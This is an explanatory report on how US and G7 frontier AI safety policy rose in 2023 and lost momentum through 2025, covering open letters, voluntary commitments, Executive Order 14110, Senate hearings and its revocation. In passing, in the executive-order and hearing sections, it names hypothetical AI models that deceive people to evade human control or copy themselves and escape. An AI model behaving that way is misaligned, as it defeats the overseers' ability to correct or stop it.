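# The loss of political momentum on frontier AI safety after 2023

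## What did governments promise on frontier AI safety in 2023?

Frontier AI safety policy is government action against catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, heads of government took up the subject, holding summits, creating public institutes and securing promises from the companies that build the systems. During 2024 and 2025, governments set aside much of that agenda to focus on economic growth, rivalry with China and removing regulatory barriers. The issue returned to US politics in 2026. How much governments gave up depends on what they had promised, which was less than the headlines of 2023 suggested.

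Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and models that were at the frontier in 2023 look ordinary now. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. This could happen in two main ways. Someone might misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Or AI systems might act against human intentions while people cannot correct or stop them, which is called loss of control.

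Many people in AI policy worry instead about harms that already happen, such as discrimination by hiring software, leaks of personal data and misinformation. Many of those who campaign against these harms thought the extinction debate was a distraction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued during Donald Trump's second term that fears about the future had become the main focus in 2023 and had often drawn attention away from passing rules and enforcing existing laws. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a milder version of this point in London in November 2023, on the sidelines of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She called the existential threats "profound" and said that, to many people, other harms from AI "also feel existential".

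The complaint is truer of the headlines of 2023 than of the main texts that the White House and the G7 produced that year, which covered bias and privacy as well as biological weapons, sometimes in the same list. AI Now's other objection, that the vast majority of the safety effort was voluntary and led by industry, is much harder to rebut.

### How the subject reached leaders

OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly after Thanksgiving 2022. Within four months, 58 percent of US adults had heard of it and OpenAI had released a more powerful model, GPT-4 (Kraus, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, 2025).

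The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, then published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It counts 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk signed (Los Angeles Times, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023), as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, whose own institute announced it (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). The Future of Life Institute also publicized the support of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

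The signatories wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, at once and for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and if the labs would not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would spend the time writing shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. They did have a long list for policymakers:

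- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks, to tell synthetic content from real
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The labs did not pause, and governments did not require them to. According to Kraus, Musk himself began planning his own AI company in the months after ChatGPT came out.

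The second public warning asked for far less, and leaders of the main AI labs signed it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence. The signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories at the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the chief executives of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and professors from Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

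The organisers of the one-sentence statement on AI extinction hoped to bring extinction risk into the range of acceptable debate, as they wrote in the announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*. The sentence did not call for a pause, a regulator, a law or any other policy. That is probably why so many people could sign. An executive who would never have agreed to stop training models could agree that extinction was bad and deserved attention.

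Not everybody believed the executives. A Los Angeles Times headline asked whether it was all a marketing ploy, and others suspected that the big labs wanted regulation to burden smaller rivals. *Vibe shifts*, from Air Street Press, an investor's blog with its own stake in the industry, reasonably replies to the second charge that if the large companies had wanted rules that hurt competitors, they should have welcomed the strict safety bill that California legislators later wrote. Instead, they opposed it or lobbied to weaken it. Their response is evidence against a regulatory plot, but it doesn't show that their enthusiasm for rules in 2023 was deep. There was also open scientific dissent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spent much of the year arguing on Twitter against those who wanted a pause.

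### Voluntary promises from the companies

President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments (public promises that no law enforces) from seven companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta joined even though its leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

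The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments by AI companies. The first matters most for catastrophic risk. The companies promised "red-teaming", in which internal and external testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's capacity to control physical systems, whether it could copy itself, and, last on the list, bias and discrimination. Companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to run it. The remaining commitments covered watermarks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, published reports on each major model, research on societal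 risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July 2023 commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. They therefore covered no product in use at the time. When eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead applied such commitments to any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model. A new model from Adobe or IBM could therefore be covered even if it was less powerful than GPT-4.

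Officials called the July commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wrote that new laws and enforcement would be needed. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The international version rested on the same assumption. In May 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, set up the Hiroshima AI Process. It produced the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions for developers. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, said that its drafters built heavily on the White House commitments (quoted in Kraus). Like those commitments, the code covers weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias and privacy. It adds models that train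 other models, and chain reactions whose damage could reach an entire city.

On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the code and called on developers to commit to it, but they had no means of compelling them. The code was voluntary guidance for use while governments worked out something more lasting. Each country could apply it in its own way, and the promised monitoring tools did not yet exist. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the wider framework around the code, which G7 ministers endorsed on 1 December, a milestone and a promising sign of international alignment. That is a fair judgement of the diplomacy, since seven governments agreed on which dangers to name, including self-replicating AI, though none of them took on a duty to regulate it.

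### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden went further on the same day by signing Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and most of this one concerned matters such as workers, civil rights, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. Its frontier provisions, mainly in section 4, included the only real obligation that the federal government placed on frontier developers that year.

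The mechanism worked in two stages. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies, with the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defence, as the legal basis. The duty fell on any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Biden's definition covered models that learn from broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well (or would after easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples of such a risk:

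- a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- a model that can evade human control through deception

The last of these describes loss of control, and it appeared in a presidential order seven months after the pause letter. A model with safeguards still met the definition, so one that would refuse to help with a nerve agent counted if it had the ability to help.

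A company that met the definition had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. It had to describe its current and planned training activities and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. Its reports also had to cover who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were secured, the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about those results. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

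"Serious risk" is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order included a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. For computing clusters, it was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and a good deal longer in practice.

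A company can work out before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold. But computation measures the size of the training effort, which is only a rough guide to danger. A smaller, better-trained model could have the same abilities and fall below the threshold. Under the order that replaced this approach in June 2026, officials instead use classified benchmarks of a system's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, the framework for developers in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting duty was mandatory.

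Even so, the reporting section only required companies to inform the government. A company had to report alarming test results, but the section did not let Commerce block a training run or release, or give officials any other power over the model. Only some of the pause letter's requests were met that year. Washington got its first system for tracking large models and large computing clusters. Companies promised watermarks and outside testing, but there was no dedicated regulator or liability law.

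### Attention, institutions and rules

In this report, political momentum means growth in official attention to an issue and in the public institutions and binding rules that address it. These three can change independently. For example, a president can talk about AI every week without any law being passed, and an institute can keep testing models long after leaders have lost interest. Much of the confusion about what happened after 2023 comes from treating the three as one.

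Political attention to AI was very high in 2023. Biden or Harris attended a meeting on AI in each of May, June and July, not counting the company signings and the executive order, according to a September White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Senators held hearings with the heads of the labs, and G7 leaders endorsed a text about self-replicating models. Hardly anyone in government had talked about AI this way a year earlier.

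Governments were only starting to build institutions for AI safety in 2023. According to Kraus, the UK announced £100 million early in the year for a taskforce that later became its AI safety institute, and the US launched its own institute in November. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and usually have no power to regulate. Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming. The guidelines were due within 270 days, in late July 2024, so much of what Biden set in motion in 2023 was still work assigned to agencies when the year ended.

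Governments made few binding rules. Congress passed no law on frontier AI, and the European Union was still finalising its AI Act when the code and the order came out, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* reported. The remaining binding rule was the order's reporting duty, which Commerce had until late January 2024 to impose. Because the duty rested on an executive order, the next president could revoke it, as Trump did on his first day back in office.

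## How did the US Congress move from the 2023 hearings to an innovation agenda?

A law would have been much harder to undo than Biden's executive order. Several senators wanted to write one in 2023, and for a few months it looked as if both parties might back a licensing agency for the most powerful AI models. Congress never passed such a law. By May 2024 the Senate's leaders on AI were asking for $32 billion a year for innovation and leaving most questions about catastrophic risk to committees.

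### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, from Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who often criticises AI companies, and from Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. The chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and that software had read in a copy of his voice.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman's answer, in the transcript printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), had three parts:

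- a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away
- safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape
- audits by experts who work for neither the company nor the agency

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would define the models that needed a licence. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold based on computing power, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as being able to manipulate people or help create new biological agents. Biden used both ideas in his executive order five months later.

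Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, plus an agency that could recall products. Montgomery disagreed with both men. She thought that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and that existing regulators could do much of the regulating.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the senator keenest to regulate AI. He wanted AI companies to need a licence, as anyone building a nuclear power plant does. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed him as a supporter of a federal AI agency along with three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. All four attended that day as visitors from outside the subcommittee.

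The two senators who led the subcommittee had doubts about creating an AI agency. Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists.

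Catastrophic risk hardly came up. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Towards the end, Marcus remarked that they had barely discussed long-term risk. Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks, and thought this was appropriate.

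The same day, Akin Gump (2023), another law firm, listed the committee's main worries as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. Kennedy was unusual in asking the witnesses to assume that part of the AI community might kill everyone. Congress took AI danger seriously at the hearing, which is often remembered for that, but most senators had in mind a repeat of social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time.

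### A licensing plan that did not become law

In July, the same subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). All three had spoken publicly about extreme risks. According to Crowell & Moring's client note *The Future is Here* (2023), it was the full committee's fifth AI hearing that year. The note described "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating the technology.

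In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for a US AI Act, which Blumenthal's office published as a short outline. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit companies that applied for a licence. To get a licence, companies would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents.

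The outline gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. It was therefore much tougher than the White House commitments of July, which applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4. The outline also addressed some of the objections the two senators had raised in May. It included strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to stop the industry from capturing the new body, and it would let victims sue, as Hawley had wanted.

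Blumenthal and Hawley argued for their plan mainly on grounds more familiar than catastrophic risk. The harms they listed included deepfakes, child abuse material, election interference, and violations of privacy and civil rights. They also wanted export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although a licensing body could have tested for both.

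Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the framework as only a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which is based on a copy from September 2024.

### Schumer's closed forums

By then most of the attention had moved to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, who decided which bills reached the Senate floor. He had formed a working group with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. No single committee has jurisdiction over all of AI, so the four wanted a process alongside the usual committee hearings. They held three briefings in the summer of 2023, the last a classified one for all senators, and then nine AI Insight Forums in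 the autumn.

At the forums, experts debated each other behind closed doors while senators moderated, unlike an ordinary hearing, where senators question witnesses in public. More than 150 experts took part, according to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, and every senator could attend. The first forum, on 13 September, had 31 listed participants. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, along with union leaders, civil rights groups and a few researchers.

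The forums were closed, so it is hard to say exactly how much time went to catastrophic risk, but their topics give a rough idea. The first of the nine was a general opening session, and six others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright and transparency. Another covered national security, and one was called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". Even if that whole forum had been about catastrophic risk, it would have been one session out of nine. People who worried about extinction may have raised it at other forums. Max Tegmark, president of the group behind the pause letter, attended the innovation forum in October, along with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

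The working group behind the forums also had no power to approve a bill, so it had to take whatever it learned back to the committees it had partly bypassed.

### The $32 billion roadmap

The working group published its conclusions, titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024, almost exactly a year after Altman's testimony. Schumer told the Senate that Congress had set out to "enhance but also regulate" AI, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. Enhancing AI is much more prominent in the document than regulating it.

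The chapter on innovation takes up a little over four pages. The four senators wanted federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure from an earlier national commission on AI. They named the agencies that should get money and several bills that Congress could use. They also included safety in one item, which asked for funding for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including the new US AI Safety Institute.

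The chapter on safeguarding against risks is less than two pages long, with no sum of money and no named bill. The senators also named no particular danger in it. They encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards", which leaves the standard to industry. Most of the rest was homework for the committees:

- consider rules based on what AI systems can do, while still allowing innovation
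- investigate the difference between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed
- develop a framework for deciding when tests before release should be compulsory
- explore whether companies and government need a centre for sharing information about AI risks

The third item fell well short of the proposals of 2023. Altman and Marcus had told senators that powerful models should have to pass tests before release, and Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed making testing a condition of a licence. The working group wanted committees to work out when such a requirement would be justified.

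The senators used tentative language throughout, even on funding. They only "encouraged" the Appropriations Committee to keep assessing how to reach $32 billion, and they could not spend the money themselves. Still, they had a target for funding, whereas their treatment of risk was a list of questions.

They were more specific about catastrophic risk in the chapter on national security. They accepted that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons and asked committees to look at how to stop adversaries from building an AI-enhanced weapons programme. They also wanted a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear secrets. In this security framing, the threat comes chiefly from hostile states or criminals who misuse AI.

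The senators were vaguer about loss of control. The introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", and a later passage discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The senators noted that nobody agreed on a definition and asked committees to find a better one, estimate how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy. At 87 words, the passage is about as long as the next item, which covers using AI to manage space debris in 78 words.

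Observers noticed the imbalance at once. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails", and The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* called the document "light on calls for specific regulations". The law firm Mintz wrote in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) that comprehensive AI legislation was still unlikely in that Congress.

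The working group could reasonably defend its roadmap. It was looking for areas of consensus, and its members reported that experts at the forums had proposed several ways to regulate risk, some based on computing power and others on how people use a system. If senators did not agree on which to choose, an accurate list of what they did agree on would look much like the roadmap.

### What happened to the frontier safety bills

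Some senators did try to write rules specifically for frontier AI. In spring 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King released a framework for extreme risks. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, the rules would cover only the very largest and most advanced models. Their developers would have to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, and a federal agency or coordinating body would oversee them. The public had until 17 May to comment, and Schumer's group released its roadmap two days before that deadline.

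This plan was narrower than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and focused much more on catastrophic risk. It also came with a promise to protect America's competitive edge, which even the senators most worried about extreme risks felt they had to make.

Todd Young, from Schumer's group, was working on another bill with Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee. They planned to require licences for deploying advanced models, according to a Politico report summarised in IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which they introduced in April 2024 with Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, had no licensing requirement. Its main safety provision would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law and tasked it with developing tests and voluntary standards.

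The Biden administration had created the institute without a statute, so a later administration could rename it or change its job without asking Congress. With a statute in place, that administration would have needed Congress's agreement to abolish the institute.

The working group cited the bill in its roadmap, but for a different part, a series of prize-style "grand challenges" to speed up science and engineering. It separately asked for funding for the safety institute but did not ask Congress to make the institute permanent. The omission was odd because Young had signed the roadmap and sponsored the bill.

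In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill with no licensing requirement. The full Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The House report

The House of Representatives reached a similar position through a task force. House leaders appointed 24 members, half from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force published its report in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

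The task force wanted Congress to move in small steps and to rely on the agencies that already oversee each industry, such as health care and finance. Montgomery had recommended something similar in May 2023, when Graham had found it hard to believe that anyone could oppose a new agency. The task force's report has chapters on subjects from farming to small business, but none specifically on catastrophic risk. It discusses weapons in connection with open models, which anyone can download. The task force found little evidence for restricting these models, and recommended evaluating biological, chemical and nuclear threats and continuing to monitor the risks. It also wanted the government to keep investing in research.

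One chapter dealt with preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, which the task force wanted Congress to study carefully. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to go much further by imposing a moratorium on state AI laws.

### Did Congress change its mind?

Critics of the industry tend to describe these eighteen months as a reversal. The AI Now Institute points to August 2024, when eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor opposing SB 1047, a state bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI developers. They said they were "very concerned" about its effect on the state's innovation economy. SB 1047 was far milder than a federal licence, so on this view the Democrats' opposition suggests that something had changed since Altman's hearing.

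The letter may not show that Congress changed its mind, because it came from the House, whereas the calls for licensing had come from the Senate. AI Now does not show that any of the eight had ever wanted strict federal rules. Proving a change would require finding members who backed binding rules in 2023 and dropped them in 2024. Young is the most likely example, if the report of his licensing plan was right. But Romney's group was moving towards rules for extreme risks during the same months in which Congress is supposed to have turned to innovation.

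It seems more likely that a majority for binding rules never existed. Neither chamber voted on a licensing bill, so only a rough count of supporters is possible. Graham, Durbin, Welch and Booker wanted an agency in May 2023, and Welch was working on a bill for one with Michael Bennet. Adding Blumenthal and Hawley, Cantwell and Young, and the four in Romney's group gives 13 senators. Others would surely have voted yes, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and a licensing bill would then have gone to a Republican-controlled House.

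The 13 didn't agree with each other either. Welch wanted a commission that would also handle social media, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to cover facial recognition as well as GPT-4, and Romney's group wanted to regulate only the developers of the very largest models. In 2023 a senator could support "regulating AI" without choosing among these approaches, but writing a bill would have required a choice.

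The case for innovation predated 2024. At the May 2023 hearing, Welch asked about the perils of a regulatory agency, and Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else would make faster progress. Blackburn spent much of her time on how Tennessee companies could use AI and on songwriters' rights.

Senate leaders did change which subject they put first. In 2023 they spent hours listening to people who wanted AI regulated, and in 2024 they endorsed a spending target. This matters because Schumer controlled the Senate floor, and a determined leader can sometimes build a majority that isn't there at the start. He might have failed to pass a licensing bill. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have been much easier to pass, since a committee had approved it and its standards were only voluntary, but he never brought it to a floor vote.

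## What did the US executive branch reverse in 2025?

Congress had passed no frontier safety law, so when Donald Trump returned to office, he could end the one binding federal duty on frontier developers by executive order. State AI laws were harder to block. Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025, so Trump tried through executive action.

### The promise to repeal Biden's order

Within about two months of Biden signing Executive Order 14110, Trump was promising to cancel it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said that on day one he would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform, dated 8 July. In a short passage on AI, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, the party called Biden's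 order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". It said Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

Republicans did not mention in this pledge that Biden's order dealt with catastrophic risk. They campaigned against it as an order about political bias.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, had a more serious objection, that the White House should not have tried to make AI law by decree. Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act to demand reports about a technology that Congress had never voted to regulate. That may trouble even people who think the reports were useful.

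### What ended on 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), published in the Federal Register. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he rescinded that day, according to the White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The legal database Counsel Stack lists the AI order as item (ggg), the 59th on the list.

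The reporting requirement lost its legal basis immediately. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule, so no separate requirement remained once the order was revoked. Agencies also no longer had instructions to finish the work Biden had ordered. Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that they had already frozen that work by the end of the week.

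Work already finished under the order was harder to undo. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on how agencies use AI in high-risk areas such as government benefits, and to a final rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes. Revoking an executive order doesn't repeal a final rule, because the agency has to do that itself. The revocation also didn't cancel the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023, which were separate from the order.

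Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its new goal was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears in the order only once, where it cites the title of Biden's order.

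In practice, Executive Order 14179 mostly set out a process for removing Biden-era policies. Trump told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder the new goal. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and offer exemptions in the meantime. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Gastfriend called the order a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

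The reversal was less thorough than Trump's campaign had suggested. The budget office replaced the two memoranda in April 2025 but still required agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them. Trump also kept Biden's last AI order, on building data centres and power supplies, until July, according to Counsel Stack.

For frontier safety, the government mainly lost information. From 20 January 2025, a company training the largest model in the world no longer had to tell the federal government that it was doing so, or what its testers had found.

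### Was "safety" a cover for censorship?

The administration and its supporters gave two main reasons for the reversal: competition with China and the cost of regulation, and a belief that "AI safety" had become a cover for making chatbots repeat progressive opinions. Fortune noted that Elon Musk, by then a Trump adviser, had been warning about "woke AI" that reflects liberal biases. The Blaze's opinion article *Trump’s AI vision* accused Biden of using AI policy to advance the censorship of conservatives. It also criticized sections on "equity, climate change, and hypothetical existential risks", treating the three as one subject.

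A few companies build the systems that millions of people now ask about history, medicine and politics, and they decide during training what a model should refuse and how it should treat contested questions. There is a decent argument that officials who praise these companies for making models "safe", and who count bias and misinformation as safety problems, are putting pressure on the companies over what the models say, even if they never order censorship. Biden's White House did combine these subjects in the red-teaming commitment of July 2023.

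Supporters could also point to an embarrassing failure by Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 depicted America's founders and German soldiers from the Second World War as people of various races. Google had wanted more diverse pictures, but these were historically inaccurate, and it temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

But the example is weak evidence against Biden's reporting duty, because Biden had not required Google's choice. A company could have fully met the duty whatever the political slant of its model's answers. If censorship was the worry, Trump could have removed the passages on equity and kept the reports on weapons tests, but he revoked both.

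Trump's own policy also makes it hard to see the dispute as a conflict between government influence and free speech. In July 2025 he signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Officials now had to judge whether a model's answers were neutral, and companies that wanted federal contracts had a reason to care what those officials thought. This is close to the kind of pressure Republicans had objected to, although a government may choose what it buys and the order did not apply to the public.

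The association with "woke AI" gave Republicans a reason to distrust all talk of AI safety, including the discussion of weapons risks, which many of them would otherwise have supported. Within five months of the inauguration, the Commerce Department had removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The strategy Gastfriend was waiting for came out on 23 July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, all serving a race with China (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable" (White House, 2025, *White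 House Unveils America's AI Action Plan*).

The plan argues against regulation on the grounds that AI is at an early stage, that its benefits are very large, and that federal or state bureaucracy could smother it. It calls on agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI. It also suggests that federal money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. It asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk.

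People who describe 2025 as a plain abandonment of safety tend to leave out the rest. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* entry lists interpretability, evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities, and the passages behind that list are fairly specific:

- On evaluation, the plan gave the renamed institute the job of testing frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, in partnership with their developers.
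- On biosecurity, it called for all institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. It wanted this enforced, where earlier practice had relied on suppliers vouching for themselves.
- On interpretability, which is the study of why a model produces a given output, it admitted that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier systems well. It proposed a research programme on this and on controlling AI systems.

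The third passage comes close to describing loss of control, but the stated worry is the practical one that armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

These passages suggest that the administration shared several of the Biden team's fears about frontier AI, particularly about weapons, but disagreed about who should have to act on them. Biden had required developers to report their test results. The plan instead assigned the work to government agencies and to the buyers and sellers of DNA, and left developers free to cooperate or not. It contained instructions for agencies but created no legal duty for companies, and the research it proposed needed money and staff.

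### The ten-year moratorium

With the federal reporting duty gone, the states were the main source of binding AI rules. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. It contained no national standard to replace them.

Putting preemption in a budget bill let Republicans avoid the Senate's usual 60-vote hurdle. But Senate rules require each part of such a bill to have a real effect on the budget, and a ban on state AI laws alone has little. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband money. Under his version, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Opponents argued that the provision might also put states'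 existing broadband grants at risk.

The ban had opponents in both parties. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had spoken up for songwriters at Altman's 2023 hearing, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or image. She then withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak, and moved to strike the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

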